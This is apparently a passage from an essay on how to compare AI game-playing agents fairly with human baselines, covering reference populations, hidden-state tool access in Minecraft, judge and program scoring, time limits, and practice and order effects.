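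This may have happened in the picture-memory task. The original participants saw two photographs and chose the one they had seen before. In CogArena the agent sees one computer-generated pattern at a time and decides whether it is old or new. Fernandez and colleagues converted the human results with a formula that assumes people favour neither answer. They also think the patterns are easier to tell apart than the photographs, which would make the human figure too low and the agents' scores too high. But the patterns could be harder to tell apart, because people remember photographs of real objects well and may confuse patterns that differ only in shape, colour, filling and angle.

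Fernandez and colleagues chose four figures themselves, including two for how often a player runs out of time, which they set at 2% and 5%. The agents played without deadlines, so they automatically did better than the supposed human average on both measures.

Fernandez and colleagues document these problems themselves. An appendix gives the source of each task's human figures, how they derived them and the known differences between the old task and the new one. A published script records which participants each derived figure comes from. Where the original study had several versions of a task, they kept only the people whose version matched the new one, 29 of 116 in a word-memory task and 99 of 296 in one about phishing emails. They decline to compare agents with people on CogArena itself until people have played it, and they call collecting those results their first priority.

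*VISTA* has less of this difficulty, because the people and the agent had largely the same tasks. It does have a problem with populations. Besides ARC-AGI-3, it borrows human scores from GameWorld, AI GameStore and BabyVision, a set of picture puzzles:

| Benchmark | People behind the human score | Human score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameWorld | one graduate student, new to the games | 55.3% | 63.3% |
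| AI GameStore | the median player from an online panel | 100 | 120, 149 and 140 in three runs |
| BabyVision | the average of 16 adults with university degrees | 92.3% | 63.2% |

The main comparison labels all of these people "human players", although an appendix describes each group properly. The reference population changes from row to row, and sixteen graduates are probably a stricter standard for a picture puzzle than an online panel would be. The agent is ahead in two rows and behind in the third. This may be because it plays games better than it interprets pictures, but the change in reference population could also contribute.

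Whether a paper can borrow a human baseline also depends on how much detail the original study reported. *VISTA* used only 39 of BabyVision's 388 questions (20 mazes and 19 line-following puzzles), but it could still calculate the right human score because the original study gives separate results for mazes (95.0%) and lines (89.5%). *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) makes its detailed comparisons on 31 of GameWorld's 170 tasks. The GameWorld paper gives the students' results only by type of game, so they can't serve as a baseline for those 31 tasks. A score on the 31 tasks also can't be compared with the human score of 55.3%, which comes from a different set of tasks.

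### One agent and three headlines

The same 63.3% supports opposite headlines depending on which of the two GameWorld students it is compared with. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a set of Minecraft tasks, and researchers recruit 20 newcomers, who average 35%, 20 regular players, who average 60%, and 20 experts, who average 90%. A journalist who hears about only one group could write a headline that is accurate for that group but not for the other two. The headline would be that AI beats humans at Minecraft if the group was the newcomers, that it plays as well as humans if it was the regular players, and that it is still far behind humans if it was the experts.

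The simplest remedy is to name the group, as in "better than newcomers and worse than experts". If there is room for only one group, the choice should depend on the claim. Regular players are the natural standard for claims that an agent plays at human level, and experts for claims that it is superhuman. Newcomers are a fair standard when the game is also new to the agent, but that is hard to establish. A model trained on Minecraft guides and videos is not a newcomer, even if it has never played. *VISTA* acknowledges a similar doubt about its own results, because its models were released after the public games and may have been trained on them.

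A single human average across all the groups still depends on how many players come from each. With ten newcomers, six regular players and four experts, the average is 53.5%, and the agent is above it. With four newcomers, six regular players and ten experts, the average is 70%, and the agent is below it. If a paper reports only "20 human players", readers can't tell which of these samples it used, so it should publish each group's average and size.

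## Giving people and agents the same task

Researchers have to give human players the same task as the agent, with the same information, controls and scoring. The information is the same if people and the agent receive the same facts about the state of the game. The controls are the same if both can take the same actions with the same speed and precision. The scoring is the same if the same program or judges use one rule to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A study can match one of these and miss another. For example, an agent might move its character with an ordinary mouse and keyboard but receive a list of every diamond in the area, which human players don't get.

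### Which differences matter

Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a match between a person and an AI system can be unfair:

| Dimension | What may differ |
|---|---|
| Input | what each side observes, such as a screen or a list of every object's position |
| Output | the available actions, and how fast and precisely each side can carry them out |
| Experience | the time spent on this game and on similar ones |
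| Knowledge | what others have worked out about the game, such as a book of chess openings |
| Compute | computing power, which is hard to measure in a brain |
| Psychology | fear, tiredness and other states that affect only people |
| Common sense | knowledge from outside the game, for instance that dragons are dangerous |

Input and output correspond to information and controls. Scoring isn't on the list, probably because most of the matches discussed are in games such as chess, where the rules determine the winner. Experience and knowledge depend largely on whom researchers recruit and what they tell the players. Researchers can do little about the last three items.

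In the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent and a person can receive very different input. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, when it could see all the areas visible to its units at once. A person sees only one part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest. DeepMind then made the agent move a camera too, and it lost a live match to MaNa. One match can't prove that the camera made the difference, but the loss shows why the earlier wins left room for doubt.

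OpenAI's agent for the team game Dota 2 could get information and give commands more easily than a person. It received the exact health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a person has to click on each one. It cast a spell by specifying the ability and the target, while a person needs several key presses and a mouse movement that may miss. OpenAI set the agent's reaction time to 200 milliseconds, which is in theory comparable to a person's, but one AI researcher still saw it interrupt spells in ways that seemed impossible for people.

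Which of these differences matter depends on what the game is supposed to test. Canaan and colleagues cite a proposal for football matches between robots and people, whose rules should preserve "the essence of the game". A robot that ran much faster than any person could win without being good at football. AlphaGo didn't need a robot arm, and had a human helper enter the moves and place its stones, because Go isn't meant to test placing stones. The camera matters in StarCraft II because keeping track of a large map is part of the skill.

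Canaan and colleagues don't want researchers to insist on equal conditions everywhere. They argue that if every agent had to play from the picture on the screen, research on games would have to wait for computer vision to improve. This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is today, when agents such as those in GameWorld play from screenshots. They also point out that a person and an agent can get different information from the same picture. An agent can measure from the pixels whether an enemy is within range of a spell, which a person has to estimate. A person, on the other hand, will avoid fire the first time it appears in a game, without instructions.

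### How a tool finds ore that nobody has seen

In Minecraft, a person looking for diamonds sees only the walls of the tunnel and has to guess where to dig. But the game software on the player's computer keeps all the surrounding blocks in memory, including those deep inside the rock, and many Minecraft agents act through ready-made tools that use this memory. When an agent calls a tool such as mineBlock and specifies diamond ore, the tool searches the stored blocks for a match, plans a route and digs, without checking whether the character could see the ore. In several well-known agents, the search extends up to 32 blocks from the character.

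Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, measure how much this helps. Their software can run the same agent in the same world under either of two rules about which blocks it may use:

- Under the sight rule (they call it "perception-grounded"), the agent and its tools can use a block only if a straight line from the character's eye reaches it within 64 blocks, or if the character has touched, placed or broken it. The software deletes a block from the agent's records 20 seconds after the last sight of it.
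- Under the loaded-state rule, they can use every block and creature for at least 64 blocks in each horizontal direction, from the bottom of the world to the top. This is the kind of access that the usual tools have.

A small scripted test shows the difference. The character stands in a sealed stone room with an iron pickaxe, and a block of diamond ore is on the other side of the wall. The collecting tool gets the ore under the loaded-state rule, but under the sight rule it finds no target unless the character has already seen the ore.

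In the main experiment, six language models each started with nothing and had one hour of game time to get as far as possible towards the final part of Minecraft. Each model made five attempts in each of ten worlds under each rule. Three mid-sized models got a diamond in 32% to 40% of attempts under the sight rule and in 76% to 94% under the loaded-state rule. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so in 72% of attempts under the sight rule. A weaker model with access to hidden blocks could therefore look better than a stronger one without it.

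Yi and colleagues also tested several rules in between. These are the results for one of the mid-sized models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash:

| Blocks the agent could use | Attempts that got as far as a diamond |
|---|---|
| Those in sight, within a cone of 110 degrees in front of the character | 10% |
| Those in sight in any direction (the sight rule) | 32% |
| Sight rule for the model, all loaded blocks for its tools | 80% |
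| Sight rule, but with rock that no longer blocks the view | 86% |
| All loaded blocks (the loaded-state rule) | 90% |

The third row matters most for readers of papers about Minecraft agents. In that case, the model received no information about hidden blocks and could not ask for any, but its tools could still search for them. Of its 851 calls to a tunnelling tool, 737 returned the position of a target before the character had broken any blocks. The developers of some earlier agents restricted what the model receives, or told it to ask only about blocks in view, but still let the tools search everything. A reader who checks only the model's input would miss these searches.

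The problem is older than language models. Milani and colleagues write that many techniques were said to have solved ObtainDiamond, a well-known Minecraft task, but that the agents often had access to the full state of the game instead of the picture, a much smaller choice of actions, or an easier version of the game. BASALT therefore lets agents see only the picture and forbids any change to the game.

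### Thirty people with the agent's tools

The main experiment in *EviCraft* has no human players, but one of the follow-up tests does. Yi and colleagues divided the game into eleven stages and ran each separately. In the sixth, the character starts in a cave with an iron pickaxe, torches, food and other supplies, and has to make a diamond pickaxe within 15 minutes of game time. (The clock runs only while an action is under way, so thinking is free for both sides.)

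Thirty adults each made one attempt at this stage under the sight rule. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and did not pay them. All of them knew the basic rules of Minecraft. They played on a web page where they could call the same tools as the agent, with the same starting point, supplies, instruction and time. Each read a guide to the page first, but none had a practice run. The agent received its known blocks as structured data, while the volunteers saw the same blocks as a 3D model with coordinates.

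| Player | Rule | Completed | Ran out of time | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 volunteers | sight | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | sight | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | loaded-state | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | sight | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | loaded-state | 28 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sight rule, people succeeded twice as often as DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Under the loaded-state rule, the same model succeeded every time, beating the people, who had to search. If people and the model were equally good, either gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The model's 30 successes against the volunteers' 22 show that knowing where the diamonds are helps. A paper that reported only those two figures would make the model seem better than people at finding diamonds.

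The study did not test people under the loaded-state rule. If the web page had shown them the position of every ore, presumably nearly all of them would have finished in time and the model's lead would have disappeared. Testing another 30 volunteers, or even ten, would have been an easy way to check.

Even under the sight rule, the comparison isn't quite equal. The volunteers' 3D model contained the same facts as the agent's data, but a person can see at a glance where a cave continues, while the agent's language model has to work it out from a list of blocks, although it could also request pictures from the character's point of view. Some conversion was unavoidable, because a list of several thousand blocks would have been useless to the volunteers. But part of the gap between 22 and 11 may come from the format rather than from better decisions about where to dig.

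The agent could load handwritten notes on mining that explained at what depths ores occur and recommended a tunnel pattern for finding diamonds. It could also write a program that called many tools in sequence. The volunteers had a guide to the web page and whatever they remembered about Minecraft.

All the attempts started from the same point in the same world. Both numbers could be quite different in another cave, with diamonds closer to the surface or further away. Yi and colleagues use the 22 out of 30 to show that a player can find the diamonds in time without seeing through rock, and it is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence of how much better people are than the model.

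### The agent's interface or mouse and keyboard

A difference in scores is easier to explain when people play through the agent's interface. If people use a mouse and the agent uses tools, the agent may win because it never misses a click, and nobody can tell from the scores whether it also planned better. In *EviCraft*, neither side had to aim, steer around obstacles or recognise an ore by its colour, so they mostly had to choose where to search and when to try somewhere else. Shared tools also rule out doubts like those about Optimus-1, which could craft an item with one action while the human players may have had to use the mouse.

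Giving people the same task as the agents means that the human score no longer describes how people normally play Minecraft. The volunteers had advantages over an ordinary player, since the sight rule covers all directions at once, works in the dark and supplies the exact type of every block. In the table for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the rate fell from 32% to 10% when the model could use only what was in front of it, which suggests that the sight rule matters. But the volunteers couldn't use the skills they had built up with mouse and keyboard, and they had to learn an unfamiliar web page during the only attempt that counted. It isn't clear which effect is larger. It would be wrong to cite the 73% as the rate at which Minecraft players find diamonds in 15 minutes.

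Changing the interface also changes the reference population. The volunteers may have known Minecraft well, but all of them were new to the web page. Experienced players are mainly experienced with the normal controls, so much of their advantage over average players may disappear when both have to call tools from a menu.

The alternative is to give the agent a person's interface, as the SIMA Team did. The agent in *SIMA 2* receives video of the screen and responds with mouse movements, mouse clicks and 96 keyboard keys. It cannot access the game's hidden state. People can play as they would at home, so their scores measure ordinary play, as readers would expect.

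An interface can also be unfamiliar to the agent. The SIMA Team tested two ordinary Gemini models of the time that had no training in keyboard-and-mouse play, and the better one succeeded in only 7.0% of the tasks. In many of the other tasks, the models may well have chosen the right action but been unable to carry it out through key presses. A low score with mouse and keyboard is therefore weak evidence of poor planning, just as a low human score on an unfamiliar web page would be.

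The most informative design tests people and agents through both interfaces and reports all four scores. If people outscore the agent with mouse and keyboard but not with tools, the agent's problem is control. The problem is probably its decisions if people outscore it with both. Many research teams don't have the resources to test both interfaces and have to choose one. I would be reluctant to accept a claim about planning or searching unless the study used shared tools and a practice run. For a claim that an agent plays Minecraft as well as people do, the people should have a mouse and keyboard, and the agent should have no more information than the screen provides.

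### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

Agents have now reached the end of Minecraft, using information that no ordinary player has. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon into a new, randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the final opponent. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Shortly before, two community projects had reported killing the dragon, one with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and the other with a fixed seed on the Peaceful setting.

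The Gemini agents wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a free software library that controls Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back. They never saw a picture of the game. A typical program might send a character to a certain place and have it mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer supplied the exact positions of nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and an add-on planned routes around obstacles. The agents had to work out everything else, such as what to do next and which of them should do it. They wrote 2,783 programs before the dragon died.

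The programs could also read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current phase of behaviour. Between attempts, the agents used this to write rules for the fight, such as approaching the dragon only while it perches. Precise measurement also helped them find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon. To locate it, a player throws an item called an Eye of Ender, which flies towards it. One agent recorded the flight of two eyes every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their paths crossed, which was 43 metres from the right room. People use the same method, but with less exact readings.

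Minecraft players call software that shows ore through rock an X-ray mod, and many public servers ban it. Faldor and colleagues list this advantage first among the limitations of their result, and add that playing from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also note that the game was set to Easy difficulty, that the model had extensive knowledge of Minecraft, and that they describe only one run.

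How much the hidden blocks contributed is unknown. In *EviCraft*, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the Nether, a dangerous second dimension on the way to the dragon, in 52% of attempts under the loaded-state rule and in none under the sight rule. But those attempts lasted only an hour of game time, while Gemini 4 Argon, a different model, had far more time and three teammates. It might still have found its diamonds by digging without information about hidden blocks, only later. A second run under the sight rule would be the obvious way to find out.

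Faldor and colleagues recruited no human players and instead compared the agents with two public figures. On HowLongToBeat, a website where players report how long games took them, the median time for Minecraft's main story is 45 hours. The speedrun record, set by an expert trying to finish the game in a random world as fast as possible, is under seven minutes. The agents were faster than the median player but more than 230 times slower than the record holder.

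Neither figure works as a human baseline. The agents were a team of four, so their 27 hours add up to about 109 player-hours, more than twice the website's median of 45 hours. They died 605 times, or once every eleven minutes for each player. The people on the website played on unknown difficulty settings, and presumably many of them stopped to build things or explore, because Minecraft doesn't direct players towards the dragon. A proper baseline would need teams of four people on the Easy setting, some with the normal screen and some with an X-ray mod. The main claim, that agents can finish the game on their own, doesn't need a baseline because the server's log records the victory.

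### When a program does the scoring

A program can score an attempt directly if it has access to the game's state, as in research environments. In commercial games, the SIMA Team often used programs that read on-screen text, such as a message that the player has collected wood. These programs apply the same test to people and agents, but people may do things the programmer didn't expect.

The recordings of human play for BASALT counted as successes only if the player ended them manually. In 67 attempts at finding a cave, the player found one but went on exploring it instead of ending the recording. In several other recordings, the player built a waterfall and then watched it for three minutes until the time ran out. All of these counted as failures, while an attempt that lasted less than two seconds, probably because of a misplaced key press, counted as a success. Such cases are rare in that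 collection, but in a baseline with ten players, one person who misunderstands how to finish could lower the average by several points.

The rules in *SIMA 2* are stricter than those for the first SIMA agent. For some tasks, the message has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and for others the attempt fails if the player takes too many actions after finishing. These rules lowered the older agent's success rate, although the agent had not changed. A limit on actions after finishing may also be harder for people than for the agent, because the agent's training included examples of standing still once a task was complete. A person who has just picked up some wood will often walk on to the next tree. Players should know about such a rule before they start, because otherwise the baseline will partly measure whether they happened to stand still.

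### When judges do the scoring

No program can score BASALT's main tasks, so Milani and colleagues used human judges. They accepted only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 10,000 jobs on the site and had an acceptance rate of 99% or more. Conditions like these select reliable workers, but a separate test is needed to check whether they know Minecraft. The researchers also discarded answers from people who had plainly made no effort, such as those who gave the same answer every time.

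Each judge chose the better of two players or declared a draw, explained the choice in writing, and answered more specific questions, such as which player had harmed the village less. Milani and colleagues preferred comparisons to marks because judges can easily see that half an animal pen is better than no pen, but would find it difficult to give it a fair mark. However, comparisons produce a ranking and not a success rate, since the better of two players may still have failed.

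The two human experts led the overall ranking by a wide margin, and no agent outperformed them on any of the specific questions. Answers to those questions also showed details missing from the overall ranking. For example, GoUp, the agent that won the 2022 competition, made waterfalls about as often as the human players, but it chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. A program that checked only for flowing water would have scored GoUp close to human level.

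Judges took a little over six minutes on average to compare two house-building videos and write their answers. A person needs about six and a half minutes just to build one house, so some judges probably skipped parts of the videos. Skipping matters little when one player builds a house and the other walks into a wall, but it could make two good players harder to tell apart.

If judges know which player is a person, their expectations can also influence the result, so blind judging withholds this information. The BASALT judges saw no labels, but one question asked which player seemed more human-like "rather than a bot or computer player", so they knew that bots were involved. The jerky movements of a 2022 agent were probably easy to spot. If the judges preferred players who moved like people, the experts' lead is somewhat too large, but it is so large that this is unlikely to have changed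 the ranking.

The first SIMA agent, which could follow only short instructions and is long out of date, had a more careful human comparison. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) had experienced players carry out a set of tasks in the space exploration game No Man's Sky, from walking forward to identifying new animals with a scanner. Judges with at least 16 hours of experience in the game rated videos of the players and the agent under the same rules, and weren't told that the players were people. Each video usually received five ratings.

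The players passed 60% of the tasks and the agent passed 34%. A version of the agent that never received the instructions passed 11% by doing things that are common in the game. The agent's pass rate was more than half that of the players, but without the human result a reader might take it as a third of what a competent player achieves.

The judges were told to fail any attempt in which the player did something irrelevant first, even if the player then completed the task, so experienced players failed at tasks they were able to do. One opened the starship's menu before recharging a mining beam, and another, told to mine oxygen, switched to a different mode after scanning. Neither would count as a failure in ordinary play. The 60% therefore measures how directly people follow an instruction, which is what the agent was built to do, rather than how well they play No Man's Sky.

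Abi Raad and colleagues add that even a perfect player might not reach 100%, because judges disagree about ambiguous tasks. Suppose five judges each have an 80% chance of passing a flawless attempt, independently of one another. If the score is the share of judges who pass it, the attempt gets 80% on average. If the majority decides, it passes 94% of the time, and if all five have to agree, 33%. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by checking how often the judges agree. Human players provide another estimate, but only if they get the same judges and rules.

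Blind judges may still guess whether a player is a person or an agent. Researchers can check this by asking them, after they rate each video, whether they think the player was a person. If half the videos show people and the judges are right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they are nearly always right, the researchers should at least report it.

### What equal scores can hide

The gap between agents and people was much smaller in *SIMA 2*. The new agent's success rate was about twice the old one's on the same tasks, and close to that of experienced players. It nearly matched people at handling objects but was further behind in combat and gathering resources.

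For Minecraft and ASKA, which the agent had not trained on, the SIMA Team measured new players on their first attempts only, because it found that people stop being newcomers within two or three tasks. These players succeeded in about 19% of attempts on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks. The team concludes that the agent's first performance in an unfamiliar game is approaching a person's. The agent completed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, but this can't be compared with the players' 19%, because the agent presumably had to succeed in only one of 15 worlds for a kind of task to count as completed.

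The SIMA Team warns against overinterpreting its comparison, because people and the agent failed for different reasons. People were more likely to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places. If both succeed in 30% of attempts, a longer limit might help the people a lot and the agent very little. Equal success rates are therefore more informative if the researchers also report why the other attempts failed.

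## Time limits, practice and repeated attempts

In the *SIMA 2* study, people often failed because they ran out of time, so their success rate depended on how the researchers set the limit. A limit can count clock time, game time, steps or actions. Game time, unlike clock time, stops when the game pauses. Many research environments run steps at a fixed rate, so a step limit there also limits game time (Optimus-1's 3,600 to 36,000 steps were three to thirty minutes). An action limit counts only the player's inputs, not the time spent thinking between them.

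A limit on clock time favours people over a slow language model, which may need several seconds for each decision. If the game keeps moving in the meantime, the model's character may fall off the platform before the answer arrives. If the game pauses for the model, a limit on game time favours the model, which can think about a single jump for a minute without using any game time, while people have to think as the game runs. An action budget favours players who plan a lot and take few actions. People can't do this in a game that keeps moving, but they can in a puzzle that stands still between moves, at least until they get bored or reach a time limit such as the 20 minutes per game in ARC-AGI-3.

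Time limits for people and agents can differ greatly, even in a puzzle. The official ARC-AGI-3 test stops an agent after 12 hours per game, or once it has used five times the human number of actions on a part of the game. *VISTA* raised these limits for GPT-5.6 Sol to 48 hours and 2,000 actions per game. In one of the simpler set-ups it tested, this change alone improved the score for efficient play from 47.3 to 51.7 out of 100.

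The simplest remedy is to pause the game while the human or the agent thinks, as the *EviCraft* study did. But pausing a fast arcade game before every move changes the game, so the human score would not reflect how people normally play.

### GameWorld with and without the pause

Ouyang and colleagues pause each game in GameWorld while the agent's model works on its answer, so that a slow model doesn't face a harder game than a fast one. They also built GameWorld-RT, in which the game keeps running. They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that is now old, and gave each two kinds of control. With one, the model specifies keys and mouse positions, and with the other it chooses from a list of named moves such as "jump".

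| Model and controls | Seconds per action, unpaused | Success, paused (%) | Success, unpaused (%) | Progress, paused (%) | Progress, unpaused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, keys and mouse | 6.2 | 13.8 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 33.2 |
| Larger, named moves | 6.4 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 30.1 | 34.0 |
| Smaller, keys and mouse | 2.4 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 30.9 | 33.0 |
| Smaller, named moves | 3.4 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

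(The paused figures are averages over ten runs.)

All four agents did better when the game kept running while they thought, by about three percentage points in success rate. This is probably because their budget of 100 actions then covered more game time. At 6.2 seconds per action, 100 actions last more than ten minutes in the unpaused version, compared with 20 to 50 seconds of game time in the paused version. In a game such as Monkey Mart, where the player runs a shop, more may happen in ten minutes even if the player does little. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions directly.

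The three points therefore don't measure how much slow thinking hurts performance. Measuring that would require stopping the unpaused game after the same 20 to 50 seconds, when the larger model would have taken only three to eight actions.

The two students who set GameWorld's human scores also had 100 actions, counted as mouse clicks or key presses. The description of their sessions doesn't mention pausing the games. If the games kept running, the students had to react at once while the agents could take their time, which would make the human scores too low for a fair comparison. But an agent has to use an action to wait, while a student could presumably wait without using one and so get a longer game. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

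### Two minutes with an unfamiliar game

*AI GameStore* limits each play to two minutes of game time. A language model wrote the benchmark's 100 small games from descriptions of popular titles in Apple's App Store and on the games platform Steam, and the researchers then corrected them. They recruited 106 players, with an average age of 39, through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and randomly assigned each player ten games. Players could fail and start again within the two minutes, but they never returned to a game later. This gave 1,060 plays, or about eleven people per game, whose median score counts as 100.

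Seven models played each game three times. The game paused after each of its 120 seconds so the model could choose its key presses for the next second. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median across all games. The models scored below 1% of the median on 30% to 40% of the games and 10% to 30% on most of the others, and they passed it on a handful of easy ones. They took 12 to 18 times as long as people, or roughly 24 to 36 minutes for a two-minute game. If they had been limited to two minutes including pauses, they would have played only the first seven to ten seconds.

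Pausing the game while the model thinks helps it even in the 55 of 100 games without time pressure. In a sorting puzzle, a person who thinks for 20 seconds uses up a sixth of the session, while the model loses no playing time. The original conclusion still held, because the models did badly despite this help. The pause matters more now that GPT-5.6 Sol has passed the human median on the ten public games in *VISTA*. The official procedure still pauses the game, and a harness that keeps looking back at old images could hardly play otherwise. The result shows that the agent gets more out of two minutes of game time than the median person, who had to do all their thinking within those two minutes. Testing a new group of players with a pause button would show how much of the agent's lead remains.

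A two-minute score mostly measures how fast people pick up a game, because newcomers have to learn the controls, find out what earns points and make their first mistakes within those two minutes. The games get harder from level to level, so a slow starter may see only the easiest part. Two people who would be equally good after half an hour could have very different scores. The score is also little evidence of how well people plan over a longer game.

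Scores can change a lot within a few minutes. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) had 127 people each play one of four old Atari games that were new to them, for at least 15 minutes. The players were told only which keys they could use. Each earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 based on their score. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo, people averaged 356 points in their first game and about 1,000 after five minutes. A baseline from the sixth minute would therefore be nearly three times as high as one from the same players' first game.

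In three of the four games, players reached the score of the professional tester who set the usual Atari baseline. The comparison slightly favors the players, because Tsividis and colleagues plot each player's best score so far, which can't fall, while the tester's score is an average over episodes of at least five minutes.

### What a limit does to an average

Players who run out of time have no finishing time, so researchers have to decide how to count them. Suppose ten people try a task with a 10-minute limit, and four finish, in 5, 6, 8 and 9 minutes. The finishers' mean is 7 minutes. If the other six are counted as 10 minutes each, the mean is 8.8 minutes. The median over all ten people is above 10 minutes, because the fifth- and sixth-fastest players both ran out of time.

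An agent that always finishes in 9 minutes is slower than people by the first two figures and faster by the third. It also succeeds every time, while most of the people fail. A paper that reported only the finishers' mean would make the agent look worse than the average person, although only three of the ten people beat its time.

The finishers' mean also depends on the limit, even if nobody plays any differently. Suppose the other six people would have needed 11, 12, 13, 14, 16 and 18 minutes:

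| Limit (minutes) | People who finish | Finishers' mean | Mean with the rest counted at the limit | Median over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 | above 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.0 | 8.8 | above 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.5 |

A short time limit makes people look fast because the mean completion time excludes slow players who don't finish. Recording unfinished attempts as taking the full time limit includes these players but understates how long they would have needed. The median across all players avoids both problems, but it can be calculated exactly only if more than half of them finish.

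I would rather see the share of attempts finished by each minute, for both people and the agent. In this example, the share at nine minutes would be 40% for people and 100% for the agent. The finishers' mean is still useful, but only for showing how long a task takes people who can do it, and it should be reported with the success rate.

### First attempts and later ones

By the second attempt at a game, a person knows the controls and perhaps part of the map, whereas an agent starts afresh every time if the researchers erase its memory. Suppose a newcomer's chance of success rises over five attempts from 20% to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, while the agent's stays at 40%. Both average 40%, but the agent is twice as likely to succeed on the first attempt, and the person is well ahead by the fifth. Reporting results by attempt number would show this difference.

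If later attempts use the same seed, people can remember where things are in the world, whereas only their general skill carries over to a new one. The agent should repeat or change worlds as the human players do, and it should keep its notes between attempts if the study is meant to compare learning.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives both people and agents a chance to practise. Epoch AI chose a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, played mostly with cards. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives. People and agents each have ten playthroughs, and only the better of the last two counts. Both are told this, so they can use the first eight to experiment.

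Epoch AI recruited 15 people through personal and professional contacts and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Players earned 25% extra for a score of at least 10 and 50% extra for a score of at least 15. They could finish early only if they announced beforehand that their next two playthroughs would count. This is a good rule because players who could stop at any time would naturally stop after a lucky playthrough. Epoch AI excluded two people who dropped out early, which may have raised the human average a little.

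Measuring how much agents and people learned is harder. For an agent, Epoch AI subtracts its score in a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which it has to do its best immediately. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI subtracts the better of their first two playthroughs from the better of their last two. This may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew the early playthroughs didn't count. However, Epoch AI reviewed their games and found that they tried seriously from the beginning.

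In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that agents' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. The best models now average more than the median person and occasionally match the top player. The comparison with the top player is somewhat unfair to the agents, because that player used a powerful card that Epoch AI banned in September, after GPT-6 Astra had also exploited it. The human scores date from before the ban.

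### Order and fatigue

Practice raises scores and tiredness lowers them, so a task's result depends on when people play it. Suppose people play three equally difficult tasks in the order A, B, C. They succeed in 30% of attempts at A, 50% at B, when they have got used to the controls, and 40% at C, when they are tired. Task A looks the hardest only because it came first. An agent that succeeds in 40% of attempts at each task appears to beat people at A, lose to them at B and match them at C.

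If each task comes first, second and third equally often, people average 40% on all three, and the false differences disappear. Practice and tiredness still affect the overall score, but they no longer affect some tasks more than others. With only a few players, researchers should rotate the order deliberately, because a random shuffle could easily put the same task first for most players.

Shuffling the games doesn't turn later ones into true first attempts. By the tenth game in *AI GameStore*, a participant had already spent 18 minutes playing other small games with the same keys, so they knew the interface even though the game was new. For a strict newcomer score, researchers can use only the first task each person plays, so they need many more people. A fixed order is right when later tasks build on earlier ones, as the levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game do. The agent then needs the same order.

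Repeating the first task at the end can help to detect fatigue. If people do no better the second time, tiredness has probably cancelled out what they learned. A paper can report the order and length of the sessions in one sentence, and without this information readers can't tell whether people scored low on the last tasks because the tasks were hard or because they were tired.

### What people know before they start

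People bring a lot of knowledge to a game they have never played, and a little help can quickly add to it. Tsividis and colleagues gave 72 people the original instruction manual for Frostbite before they played, and showed another 72 a video, under 90 seconds long, of a fairly good player. In their first game, those who read the manual averaged 1,848 points and those who watched the video averaged 1,144, compared with 356 for people who had neither. Reading the manual helped more than five minutes of play. A baseline for newcomers therefore means little unless the paper reports what they read or watched beforehand.

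Another 63 people played with the birds, fish and other animals blurred. They averaged 417 points, not significantly different from 356. Tsividis and colleagues think that knowing what a bird is helps very little here, since birds in the game can push the player around, unlike real ones. They believe more general knowledge matters, such as expecting objects to stay in one piece and behave consistently.

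Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this kind of knowledge more thoroughly. They built a small platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, then changed its appearance while leaving the rules and the map almost entirely alone. A new group of 120 people played each version, with no explanation of the goal and a limit of 30 minutes:

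| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among coloured decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed at once | about 20 | about 40 |

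The original version is easy because people recognise the key, the door and the spikes. When they saw only coloured blocks, 42 of 120 reached the key before the door, compared with nearly everyone in the original. Familiar controls also matter. In another version, reversing the arrow keys alone raised the average time to about three minutes.

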